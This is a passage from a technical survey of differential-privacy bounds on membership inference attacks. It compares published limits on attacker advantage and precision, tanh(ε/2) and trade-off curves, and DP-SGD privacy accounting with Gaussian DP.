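Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) proved a simpler limit earlier, in *White-box vs Black-box*. They showed that the probability of membership after seeing the model is at most the prior plus ε/4. The ε/4 comes from the logistic curve, which converts log-odds to a probability and whose slope is never more than 1/4. The slope is that steep only near a probability of 50%, so the limit is tight there and loose elsewhere. At ε = 1 it gives 75% for a prior of 50%, close to the exact 73.1%, but it gives 26% for a prior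 of 1%, where the odds form gives 2.7%. Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded from their limit that ε = 0.01 would be sufficient for membership privacy. By the odds form, a person whose prior probability of membership is 1% already stays below 3% at ε = 1, so how small ε must be depends a good deal on who is at risk and who the attacker is.

Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) proved in *Bounding Membership Inference* that the same odds limit applies to the precision of any attack, the share of its accusations that are right. In their setting, each record in a large pool enters the training set independently with its own probability. They pair every dataset that contains the target with the same dataset without the target. Within each pair, the definition of ε-DP limits how much more often the first dataset leads to an accusation. The ratio of the probabilities of drawing the two datasets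 is the target's prior odds. Summing over the pairs gives the limit.

Thudi and colleagues use this formula to show that a developer can lower the prior on purpose. If a company trains on a random 1% of its records, ε = 2 keeps every attacker's precision at or below 6.9%. They ran LiRA on models trained on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that drawing a random subset before training weakened the attack more than a stricter privacy guarantee did. The company must have far more data than it needs for training and must keep secret which records it drew. The attacker in this setting already knows the pool, so the 6.9% limit does not protect a patient who wants to hide being in a hospital's pool at all.

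### Which prior each limit assumes

The published limits are easy to confuse, because some assume a fair coin and others let the prior vary:

| Source | What it limits (δ = 0) | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | Advantage: at most e^ε − 1 | 50% |
| Erlingsson and colleagues | Advantage: at most 1 − e^(−ε) | 50% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | Probability of membership: at most prior + ε/4 | Any |
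| *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* | Advantage at a chosen false positive rate | 50% |
| The same paper | Precision at a chosen false positive rate | Any |
| Thudi and colleagues | Precision: odds at most e^ε × prior odds | Any |
| Lassila and colleagues | Probability of membership: odds at most e^ε × prior odds | Any |

The attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, does not depend on the prior probability of membership. It equals twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, in general only when a candidate is equally likely to be a member or a non-member. If only 1% of candidates are members, an attacker who always answers "non-member" is right 99% of the time but has an advantage of 0.

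*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, by Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, argues for measuring precision when members are rare. Their example is an epidemic, where the members are patients admitted to a hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city. With ε = 5, a false positive rate of 1% and a hundred non-members for every member, the advantage can be as high as 0.98, but precision is at most about 50%. They conclude that the advantage grossly overestimates the threat in this case.

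That seems too strong. An attacker who goes from about 1% to 50% confidence that a patient's record was in the training data has learned a great deal, even if the final answer is no better than a coin toss. The attacker can also accuse less often, and at a false positive rate of 0.5% the limit on precision rises to about 60%.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, apply a much stricter standard for what counts as a real threat. They point out that even a true positive rate reported at a very low false positive rate does not account for how rare members are. They count an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members. Few published attacks look dangerous by such standards, and they conclude that developers may be giving up accuracy for stronger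 defences than they need.

Meeting their bar means raising the probability from 10% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by 171. A learner with a pure ε below 5.1 therefore rules out every attack that would qualify. The threshold is 7.5 for a prior of 1% and 2.9 for a prior of 50%.

The main disagreement is over whether a single prior can represent all attackers. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the two rates because they do not depend on the share of members in the population, which is often unknown. An insurer scanning a whole city may start from 0.1%, whereas a neighbour who has seen Alice at the clinic may start from 50%. With the same model at ε = 4, the insurer can reach 5.2% and the neighbour 98.2%. A developer can't know in advance which of them will attack. The factor e^ε applies to both, which is a good reason to state the guarantee as a factor and treat any particular probability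 as an illustration. The 95% bar is also debatable, since an insurer might turn down an applicant on much weaker evidence.

### Precision when δ is above zero

The odds limit holds only when δ is exactly zero. If δ is positive, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate has no limit for attackers who accuse very rarely. An attacker can identify a fraction δ of the members with no false positives, so every accusation it makes is correct.

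Thudi and colleagues show that this happens with the noise used in ordinary private training. Their model has a single weight, and the learner takes one training step. One record is always in the data and leaves the weight unchanged. The other is in the data with probability 50% and lowers the weight by 1. The learner then adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 4.04, enough for ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−5). The attacker answers "member" when the final weight falls below a threshold. As the threshold decreases, the attacker's precision approaches 100%, whereas a pure guarantee with ε = 1 would cap it at 73.1%.

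In practice the excess is tiny. For precision to pass 73.1%, the attacker needs a weight about four standard deviations below the starting value. Such a weight occurs in about 9 runs in 100,000 with the second record and 3 in 100,000 without it, which gives a precision of 73.4%. With a threshold eight standard deviations down, precision is about 88%, but the attacker would make, on average, only one accusation in hundreds of trillions of runs.

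Thudi and colleagues also give a version of the limit that covers this case. Writing t for the attacker's true positive rate on the target, it is equivalent to

odds after the accusation ≤ e^ε × odds before it ÷ (1 − δ/t)

as long as t is larger than δ. With ε = 1, δ = 10^(−5) and a prior of 50%, an attacker who finds the member in 1 run in 1,000 is limited to 73.3%, hardly different from the pure case. For 1 run in 10,000 the limit is 75.1%, and for 1 in 50,000 it is 84.5%. An attacker who succeeds in no more than 1 run in 100,000 faces no limit on precision.

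## Why the limit is loose for one example and exact for two copies

The memorisation score and an attacker's advantage have the same cap, 1 − e^(−ε), because the same four lines of algebra prove both. No ε-DP learner can reach that cap with a single example. The highest possible score is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which at ε = 1 is 0.462 rather than 0.632. The cap 1 − e^(−ε) is exact for the effect of adding two copies of an example.

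### The half of the guarantee that the proof leaves out

The four lines give a score of 1 − e^(−ε) only if p = 1 and q = e^(−ε). At ε = 1, models would have to give the example its training label in every run with it and in 36.8% of runs without it. They would then fail to give the label in 63.2% of runs without the example and in none of the runs with it. ε-DP requires the first share to be at most e^ε times the second, which is impossible when the second is 0, so a learner like this does not satisfy ε-DP for any finite ε.

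The proof misses the problem because it uses the guarantee in one direction only: adding the example multiplies the probability of R by at most e^ε. The models outside R also form a set, and removing the example can multiply their probability by at most e^ε. A private learner therefore has to satisfy two inequalities at once:

p ≤ e^ε q

1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p)

Adding them gives 1 + (p − q) ≤ e^ε (1 − (p − q)). Solving for the score,

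p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows.

Some learners reach this cap. Both inequalities become equalities when q = 1/(1 + e^ε), the probability of a false answer in Warner's survey, and p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the probability of a truthful one. For example, at ε = 1, a learner could check only whether a certain photo is in its data, then return a model that predicts the photo's label with probability 73.1% if the photo is present and 26.9% if it is absent. No other record affects the result, so the learner is 1-DP on every dataset, and the photo's score is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. Any lower cap would need an assumption about the learner beyond ε-DP.

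The extra inequality tightens the cap only for labels that models would often give anyway. At ε = 1, it lowers the highest possible score from 0.4 to 0.253 when q = 0.6, and from 0.1 to 0.063 when q = 0.9. When q is below 1/(1 + e^ε), the companion form (e^ε − 1)q is already exact, so the extra inequality changes nothing for mislabelled or very unusual examples.

An easy example can also show that ε is larger than the example's score suggests. In the earlier example, models predicted the typical ship photo's label in 99% of runs trained with the photo and 97% of runs trained without it, for a score of 0.02. The ratio 0.99/0.97 shows only that ε is at least 0.02. But including the photo cut the models' error rate on it from 3% to 1%, a factor of three, so ε is at least ln 3, about 1.10.

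The bound 1 − e^(−ε) is exact if the guarantee covers only adding an example or only removing one. If adding an example can't multiply the probability of any event by more than e^ε, but removal is unrestricted, a learner can have p = 1 and q = e^(−ε). If only removal is restricted, a learner can reach the same score with q = 0 and p = 1 − e^(−ε). In the second case, a model that gives the label must have had the example in its data, a certainty that the two-way guarantee prevents.

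### Three published caps

In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020), Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues proved the tighter cap for membership inference by adding the two inequalities in this way. Their attacker knows every record but one and must work out which of two candidates the learner used as the missing record. They also proved the cap for the game of Yeom and colleagues, where the attacker knows much less.

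The table compares their bound for δ = 0 with the earlier bounds from Yeom and colleagues (e^ε − 1) and Erlingsson and colleagues (1 − e^(−ε)).

| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^(−ε) | tanh(ε/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.393 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.632 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 6.389 | 0.865 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| 8 | 2,980 | 0.9997 | 0.9993 |

Dividing tanh(ε/2) by 1 − e^(−ε) gives e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the chance of a truthful answer in the survey. The tighter cap is therefore about half the older one when ε is small and nearly equal to it when ε is large. The gap is widest, at 0.172, when ε is about 0.88. At ε = 8 the correction makes no practical difference, because both caps are so close to 1 that they rule out little.

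The tighter cap makes a difference at smaller ε. If a label counts as memorised when its score exceeds 0.5, the tighter cap rules out memorisation for every ε up to ln 3, about 1.10, whereas the older 1 − e^(−ε) bound does so only up to 0.69. Under the tighter cap, a score of a implies that ε is at least ln((1 + a)/(1 − a)). A learner that averages 100% on its training data and 75% on new data therefore cannot be ε-DP for any ε below 0.51, compared with 0.29 under the older bound.

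Ünsal (2024), in *Chernoff Information as a Privacy Constraint for Adversarial Classification and Membership Advantage*, plots the same three caps and finds that the gap between the lower two gradually closes once ε passes about 4.5. Ünsal also derives 1 − e^(−ε) in a new way, from a formula for an attacker's best advantage over a number of samples. That formula is not valid for one sample. For the survey at ε = 1, it gives a best advantage of 0.113, but an attacker who believes the answer gets 0.462. The 1 − e^(−ε) cap still holds because it is looser than tanh(ε/2).

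With δ above zero, each inequality gains a δ on its right-hand side, and adding them gives

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

Humphries and colleagues state their cap in this form. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) restate it in *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* and note that it holds even for an attacker who chooses the other training records and both candidates. At ε = 1, a δ of 10^(−5) raises the cap by about 0.000005.

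### The region of possible error rates

The two inequalities limit more than the advantage. Write α for an attacker's false positive rate and β for the share of members the attacker misses, so that q = α and p = 1 − β. The inequalities become

e^ε α + β ≥ 1 − δ

α + e^ε β ≥ 1 − δ

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that a learner is (ε, δ)-DP exactly when both of these inequalities hold for every attacker and every pair of neighbouring datasets. They credit Wasserman and Zhou with an earlier result that pure ε-DP implies the inequalities.

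The result is easiest to see on a square, with α on the horizontal axis and β on the vertical axis. An attacker who ignores the model and accuses people at random is on the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. A perfect attacker would be at the bottom left corner, where both rates are zero. Differential privacy rules out the region around this corner, bounded by two straight lines that, for δ = 0, meet where α and β both equal 1/(1 + e^ε). At ε = 1, an attacker at that point wrongly accuses 26.9% of non-members and misses 26.9% of members.

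The advantage is 1 − α − β, so attackers with equal advantage lie on a line parallel to the diagonal, and the advantage increases as the line moves towards the bottom left corner. The furthest such line that still touches the permitted region passes through the point where the region's two boundary lines meet, so the maximum advantage is tanh(ε/2). Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues draw this picture and observe that the older, looser caps correspond to parallel lines that do not touch the region.

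The lower edge of the region is a trade-off function, a curve that gives the lowest possible β at each α. For (ε, δ)-DP it is

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)}

At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the formula gives these values:

| False positive rate | Fewest members missed, using e^ε α + β ≥ 1 alone | Using both inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
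| 36.8% | 0% | 23.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 18.4% |
| 90% | 0% | 3.7% |

So an attacker who wrongly labels half of all non-members as members must still miss at least 18.4% of members, whereas the old proof did not rule out finding all of them.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), by Dong, Roth and Su, uses the curve itself as the guarantee. A learner is f-DP if no attacker can get below the curve f for any pair of neighbouring datasets. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that f can be any convex, continuous curve that never rises and never goes above 1 − α, the level that random accusations achieve. A curve can describe a learner more precisely than one pair of ε and δ, because a learner usually satisfies many pairs at once and each rules out a different part of the square. For an f-DP learner, the cap on the advantage is the largest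 value of 1 − α − f(α).

Kairouz and colleagues also found an algorithm that fills the whole region for a given ε and δ. It works like the survey, except that with probability δ it reveals the true answer and makes clear that it is true. An attacker's best advantage against it is δ + (1 − δ) tanh(ε/2), which equals the cap of Humphries and colleagues.

A stronger result also holds. For any two neighbouring datasets and any (ε, δ)-DP learner, someone who has only this survey's answer to "which dataset was it?" can use random choices, and no further data, to generate a model with exactly the same probabilities as the learner would. An attacker therefore learns no more about one record from a network with millions of weights trained by such a learner than from a single noisy answer.

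A claimed ε is false if an attacker's error rates fall outside the region for that ε. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues use this to show that ε is at least the larger of ln((1 − δ − α)/β) and ln((1 − δ − β)/α). For an attacker with a 20% false positive rate (α) who misses 5% of members (β), and a negligible δ, the values are 2.77 and 1.56. The larger value comes from how rarely the attacker labels a member as a non-member, while the logarithm of the ratio of the true to the false positive rate gives only 1.56.

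### Any score between 0 and 1

Che and colleagues prove a limit for any score between 0 and 1, and it tightens in the same way. If an attacker answers "member" with probability equal to the score, the attacker's advantage equals the change in the average score, so that change cannot exceed tanh(ε/2).

The cap is exact for these scores too. A learner reaches it by drawing one of two survey answers and returning a language model that gives a planted word probability 1 for one answer and 0 for the other. The same cap explains the 0.462 in the earlier log-loss example with models G and B.

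Text that occurs often is harder to memorise in this sense. The extremal learner only checks whether the sentence is present, so planting it has no effect if another document already contains it. Suppose one document in a million contains the sentence, and the learner trains on a million random documents. The chance that none of the others contains it is about 37%, and the score falls from 0.462 to 0.170. Che and colleagues give the general factor as (1 − ω)^n, for a sentence with frequency ω in a dataset of n documents.

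### Two copies

A dataset may contain the same example several times, for instance when a web page appears at several addresses. Feldman's score for one copy compares the full dataset with a dataset that still contains the others. Whoever wrote the page is more likely to care about the combined effect of all the copies. Let q be the probability that the model gives the label with no copies in the data, m the probability with one copy, and p the probability with two.

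Neighbouring datasets differ by one copy, so the guarantee applies to each step separately. From no copies to one, m ≤ e^ε q. From one copy to two, the inequality for the models that do not give the label says 1 − m ≤ e^ε (1 − p), or p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − m). Putting the limit on m into the limit on p gives

p ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) + e^(−ε) · e^ε q = 1 − e^(−ε) + q

Subtracting q from both sides gives p − q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε). This bound is loose for one example but exact for two copies.

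A learner can reach the 1 − e^(−ε) limit with two copies by noisy counting. It counts the copies and adds a random whole number whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε for each step away from zero. If the noisy count is at least 1, it returns a model that gives the label. At ε = 1, this happens in 26.9% of runs with no copies, 73.1% with one and 90.1% with two. Two copies therefore raise the probability by 0.632, which equals the limit, while the first copy alone raises it by 0.462, the maximum possible for one copy.

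The usual shortcut gives a valid but weaker bound because it leaves out the limit on what happens with one copy. A learner that is ε-DP for one copy is 2ε-DP for two, so its score for both copies is at most tanh(ε), or 0.762 at ε = 1. To reach 0.762, the learner would need to give the label in 11.9% of runs with no copies and 88.1% with two. But starting from 11.9%, it could give the label in at most 32.4% of runs with one copy, and therefore at most 75.1% with two.

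Che and colleagues derive the cap for any number of copies k. It is 1 − e^(−kε/2) when k is even and 1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2)/(e^ε + 1) when k is odd. In the extreme case, the early copies each multiply the probability of the label by e^ε, and the later ones each divide the probability of any other result by e^ε. Noisy counting reaches the cap for every k if the learner sets its threshold about halfway between 0 and k.

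| Copies | Exact cap, ε = 0.1 | tanh(kε/2), ε = 0.1 | Exact cap, ε = 1 | tanh(kε/2), ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.632 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.149 | 0.802 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 0.181 | 0.197 | 0.865 | 0.964 |
| 8 | 0.330 | 0.380 | 0.982 | 0.9993 |

The exact cap still rises quickly with the number of copies. At ε = 1, eight copies leave a learner almost free to memorise the label, so the exact cap offers little more reassurance than the shortcut to someone whose text appears all over the web.

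*Gaussian Differential Privacy* gives the general rule behind these numbers, which is to apply the one-step limit k times to get the trade-off function for k copies. This rule cannot be improved in general. With many copies and a small ε for each, the result approaches the curve for telling apart two Laplace distributions (double-sided exponential curves) whose centres are kε apart, and no single pair of ε and δ describes that curve. For a hundred copies at ε = 0.01, the rule gives a cap of 0.393, while the shortcut gives 0.462.

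### Replacing one example by another

Replacing an example also takes two steps, and the intermediate dataset contains neither the old example nor the new one. If a learner is ε-DP for adding or removing a record, the algebra for two copies applies unchanged, where q is now the probability of the event with the other example in the data. Swapping one example for another can therefore change the probability of any event by at most 1 − e^(−ε). With an (ε, δ) guarantee, the limit is 1 − e^(−ε) + 2δe^(−ε).

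This cap is exact too. Suppose a learner counts how often a certain photo is labelled "ship" in its data, subtracts the number of times it is labelled "dog", and adds the same noise as before. If the result is at least 0, the learner returns a model that labels the photo "ship". At ε = 1, this happens in 26.9% of runs if the data contain the photo once, labelled "dog", in 73.1% if they don't contain it, and in 90.1% if they contain it once, labelled "ship". Changing the label from "dog" to "ship" therefore raises the probability by 0.632, which is 1 − e^(−1).

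The right cap therefore depends on which kind of neighbour the paper used for its ε and which comparison the reader cares about:

| ε covers | Comparison | Cap for δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing a record | Example present or absent | tanh(ε/2) |
| Replacing a record | One example or another | tanh(ε/2) |
| Adding or removing a record | One example or another | 1 − e^(−ε) |
| Replacing a record | Example present or absent | None from ε alone |

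The membership game of Yeom and colleagues also compares one example with another, because the non-member is a fresh draw and the training set stays the same size. But the game averages over random targets and replacements, whereas the third row of the table covers the worst possible pair. If a developer reports ε for adding or removing a record, the advantage in that game is at most tanh(ε/2), or 0.462 at ε = 1.

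An attacker's advantage, averaged over all targets, is at most tanh(ε/2). To derive this, fix the other records and rescale each model's probability so that it equals 1 when the learner trains on those records alone. Adding a target changes this value to between e^(−ε) and e^ε. Let m be the average value over all targets. The attacker's best strategy is to accuse the targets whose value is above m, and the average gain is then at most (e^ε − m)(m − e^(−ε))/(e^ε − e^(−ε)). This equals tanh(ε/2) at m = 1. Since m averages 1 over all models and the formula is concave in m, variation in m can only lower the bound. An attacker who targets only one rare record can still have an advantage close to 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.632 at ε = 1.

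## How private training sets ε, and sharper limits for that method

The limits so far hold for any learner with a given ε. In a neural network, ε usually comes from a training method called DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). DP-SGD adds noise of a known shape and size, so a developer can calculate directly how much an attacker could learn. For the same ε, this is usually far less than the general limits allow.

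### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeats a small step thousands of times. In each step the learner takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for them, a long list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's loss. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, set out the private version of the step, which goes like this:

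1. Draw a batch at random. Each example in the dataset joins with a small probability s, the sampling rate.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a fixed length C, shrink it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the average batch size and use the result to update the weights.

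With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8). A gradient a thousand times longer in the same direction would also become (0.6, 0.8). Non-private training often clips too, but usually after averaging the batch, which would not be enough here because one very large gradient could still determine the direction of the average.

After clipping, adding or removing one example changes the total by at most C, which is 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The weight update uses only the noisy total, so by post-processing it reveals nothing beyond that total, as Nasr and colleagues explain in *Adversary Instantiation* (2021).

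Gaussian noise cannot give a pure ε guarantee because some very rare results are almost conclusive evidence that the example was used in training, as in the one-weight case of Thudi and colleagues. The allowance δ covers these results.

### Adding up the steps

Random batches help because each example is left out of most steps. Suppose for simplicity that a step is 1-DP with respect to the examples in its batch. Take an event with probability q when a given example is not in the dataset. If the example is in the dataset, it joins the batch with probability s, and the event then has probability at most e × q. If it misses the batch, the event still has probability q, so the overall probability is at most q(1 + s(e − 1)). With 50,000 examples and batches of 250 on average, s is 0.005 and the factor is 1.0086, so the step's ε falls from 1 to 0.0086. This reduction holds only if the developer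 keeps secret which examples were in each batch.

The simplest way to combine steps is to add their ε values. Over 10,000 steps, or 50 passes through the data, that gives a useless total of 86. Adding assumes that every step gives the attacker the strongest possible evidence and that all of it points the same way. But the noise makes some steps look as if the example was absent when it was present, so the evidence partly cancels. The strong composition theorem accounts for this and gives a total of about 4.8 at δ = 10^(−5). The main term of its bound grows with the square root of the number of steps.

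Abadi and colleagues improved on this with the moments accountant, which tracks the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities with and without the training example. Strong composition uses only each step's ε and δ, whereas the moments accountant uses the distribution of the Gaussian noise. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) restates the gain: the bound on ε is smaller by a factor of √ln(1/δ), and the bound on δ is smaller by a factor equal to the number of steps times s. In the worked example, these factors are about 3.4 and 50. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists several later accountants. The most recent ones calculate the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically, and *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* treats their results as exact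 apart from rounding.

### The exact limit for Gaussian noise

Consider an attacker who sees a single number. Without the example, the number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the example, the mean is μ instead. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The attacker's best rule for maximising the advantage is to answer "member" when the number is above the midpoint, μ/2. The true positive rate is then Φ(μ/2) and the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(μ/2), so

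highest advantage = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1

Dong, Roth and Su call a learner μ-GDP (Gaussian differentially private) if detecting whether a record was in its training set is at least as hard as telling whether a single number was drawn from N(0, 1) or N(μ, 1). At μ = 1, Φ(0.5) is 0.691, so the attacker's advantage is at most 2Φ(0.5) − 1 = 0.383.

The same idea shows how much the secrecy of the batches is worth. If every example took part in all 10,000 steps with σ = 1, an attacker could add up the evidence. The example's contribution would grow by a factor of 10,000 and the noise by a factor of only 100, so μ would be 100. If an attacker knew which steps had used the example, about 50 of them, μ would be √50, or about 7. With secret batches, an approximation for large numbers of steps n is

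μ ≈ s√(n(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

In the example this is 0.66, for an advantage of about 0.26.

A learner with a Gaussian guarantee satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once. Kulynych and Honkela give the formula that links them to μ. For μ = 1 it yields these pairs, and the last column applies the cap of Humphries and colleagues to each:

| ε | δ | Cap on the advantage from this pair alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
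| 1 | 0.127 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.767 |
| 4.4 | 0.00001 | 0.976 |

The same learner satisfies all four pairs. Developers publish the last kind, with a very small δ, which gives by far the loosest limit on the advantage. The first pair gives the exact limit, because when ε = 0 the definition requires only that no event's probability change by more than δ.

The published pair (ε, δ) describes the rarest and most revealing outcomes. At μ = 1, an attacker's true positive rate can be at most 3.9 times the false positive rate when the false positive rate is 10%, 9.2 times when it is 1%, and 55 times when it is 0.001%. Converting ε to an advantage treats every outcome as if it could be as revealing as the rarest ones.

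For typical DP-SGD runs the Gaussian curve fits closely. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* recommends it as a summary when σ is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps, since it then overstates the highest advantage by at most about two percentage points. Its authors also list the values of μ that match common values of ε at δ = 10^(−5), from which the other columns follow:

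| ε | μ | Highest advantage, Gaussian | Highest advantage, from ε alone | Members found at a 1% false positive rate, Gaussian | The same, from ε alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.107 | 0.462 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.197 | 0.762 | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.354 | 0.964 | 8.0% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 0.596 | 0.9993 | 25.6% | no limit |

These figures limit memorisation too, because checking whether a model gives the training label is one possible attack. The general cap rules out scores above 0.5 only for ε up to 1.10, but DP-SGD with a good Gaussian fit rules them out up to an ε of about 6. The improvement is larger for unusual examples, such as the dog mislabelled "ship". Models trained without that photo label it "ship" in 5% of runs. At ε = 4, the general inequalities allow a score of up to 0.93. Under the Gaussian curve, models trained with the photo give that label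 in at most 23% of runs, so the score is at most 0.18.

Converting an (ε, δ) pair to μ requires knowing the training method, because some learners that satisfy a single (ε, δ) pair have no finite μ. One example is a learner that publishes a record with probability δ. Values of ε at different δ are also hard to compare. For example, Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10^(−9) is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10^(−5).

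### Calculating the advantage directly

Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, calculate the highest possible advantage against DP-SGD without using ε. For a run with ε = 4, they find that no attacker's advantage can exceed about 0.36. They report a limit of about 0.97 when it is derived from ε, while the formula tanh(ε/2) gives 0.964 at exactly ε = 4.

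Their attacker is as strong as the one in the general theory and chooses the whole dataset and the extra example. The limit holds even if the attacker sees the noisy gradients from every step. Each step is hard to analyse separately because it depends on the weights produced by earlier steps. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore start by replacing the last step with the worst case for privacy, which is pure noise if the example is absent and, if it is present, noise whose centre moves by the full distance C with probability s. They prove that this replacement cannot lower the attacker's best advantage. The new last step no longer depends on the earlier ones, so they can move it to the front and repeat the argument for the next step.

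The limit comes from a simpler problem in which the attacker sees one noisy number per training step. If the example was not in the training set, every number has mean 0, and if it was, each number has a small chance s of having mean 1/σ. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate the attacker's best advantage by simulating this problem, which takes no longer for a large model than for a small one. The limit cannot be improved for DP-SGD in general, because some sequences of steps reach it.

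Cherubin and colleagues replace the simulation with a formula. Each number in the simplified problem comes from a mixture of two normal distributions, and they approximate the mixture by a single normal distribution centred on its average. For n steps this gives

highest advantage ≈ 2Φ(s√n/σ) − 1

This limit applies to replacing one record by another, which can move the gradient by 2C instead of C. To keep the advantage below 0.02 over 5,000 steps, the sampling rate s can be at most about 0.00035σ. With σ = 1 and a million records, that allows batches of about 350.

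The approximation has an error term that shrinks as the noise grows, but the formula does not give its exact size. With s = 0.001, Cherubin and colleagues found that the formula differed from a numerical accountant by 0.01 or less for σ of at least 1 and up to 50 passes through the data. At 100 passes the difference was about 0.02. Below σ = 1 the difference was large, and they advise against using the formula there. Like any limit on the advantage, the formula is loose at low false positive rates. In one of their examples, it limits an attacker to finding 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, whereas the full trade-off curve gives a limit of 1.2%.

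The same approach covers an attacker who knows a person's record except for one sensitive attribute. Changing one attribute may alter the gradient much less than replacing the whole record, so the limit can be lower. The developer has to measure that difference during training, and publishing the resulting limit could reveal who was in the data.

Most analyses, including these two, assume that each example joins each batch independently. Ordinary training code instead tends to use every example once per pass, so a published ε may describe a slightly different procedure from the one the developer ran. In *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk analyse a version in which each example goes to one randomly chosen step in every pass. With M steps per pass and E passes, they prove that

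advantage ≤ ½√((1 + (e^(1/σ²) − 1)/M)^E − 1)

This guarantee has no error term. For the running example, with M = 200, E = 50 and σ = 1, it gives 0.37, compared with about 0.26 from the Gaussian approximation. Ertan and van Dijk also compute the exact value numerically, and find that the formula requires 15% to 25% more noise than necessary for a target advantage of 0.10 in their training runs. At fixed noise, the advantage depends mainly on E/M. Doubling the dataset at the same batch size doubles M, which reduces μ by a factor of about 1.4.

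### The attacker that the analysis assumes

Lowering the limit from 0.96 to 0.36 at ε = 4 gives up no protection, because both calculations assume the same attacker. The limits are also loose because this attacker knows much more than most real ones. In the usual analysis of a single step, which *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes as a game, the attacker knows both candidate datasets, the sampling rate and the amount of noise. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) even gives the attacker the sum of all the other examples' clipped gradients, an assumption it calls unrealistic but convenient.

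The attacker also sees every intermediate model, although a developer often publishes only the last one. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, point out that a developer can keep the intermediate models hidden by computing the gradients in-house and keeping checkpoints private. Theorists have proved much better guarantees for this case in some special settings, but Cherubin and colleagues report that they tried and failed to find a tighter limit for attackers who see only the final weights.

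Ertan and van Dijk show why there can be no such improvement for every model. They construct a linear model in which the target's gradient is the same at every step. The final weights are then the sum of all the target's contributions and all the noise, so an attacker loses very little by not seeing the individual steps. At one noise level, an attacker who sees every step has an advantage of 0.079, and the best attack on the final weights alone has 0.078. Neural networks do not have constant gradients, and Ertan and van Dijk's attacks on one stayed close to chance. But Modi and colleagues note that privacy audits have come within about 30% of the proven ε under several assumptions about the attacker. Hiding the intermediate models is therefore not a safe reason to accept a larger ε.

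### Attackers who know less

Real attacks often fail against models with large ε. In the experiments of *DIME*, five attacks on privately trained image generators fell to near chance even at ε = 10, where the Gaussian limit allows an advantage of 0.68. Other attacks might still succeed, so several groups have tried to prove limits for less informed attackers.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, assume an attacker who knows a pool of records, such as all of a hospital's patients, and knows that the learner trained on a random half of them, but not which half. A learner has practical membership privacy with parameter ε̃ for that pool if, for every record in it and every set of outputs, the probability of an output in that set when the record was used is within a factor of e^(ε̃) of the probability when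 it was not. Both probabilities are averaged over the other records that the random half might contain. Differential privacy requires the same factor for every possible choice of the other records, and for every pool, so every ε-DP learner has ε̃ no larger than ε.

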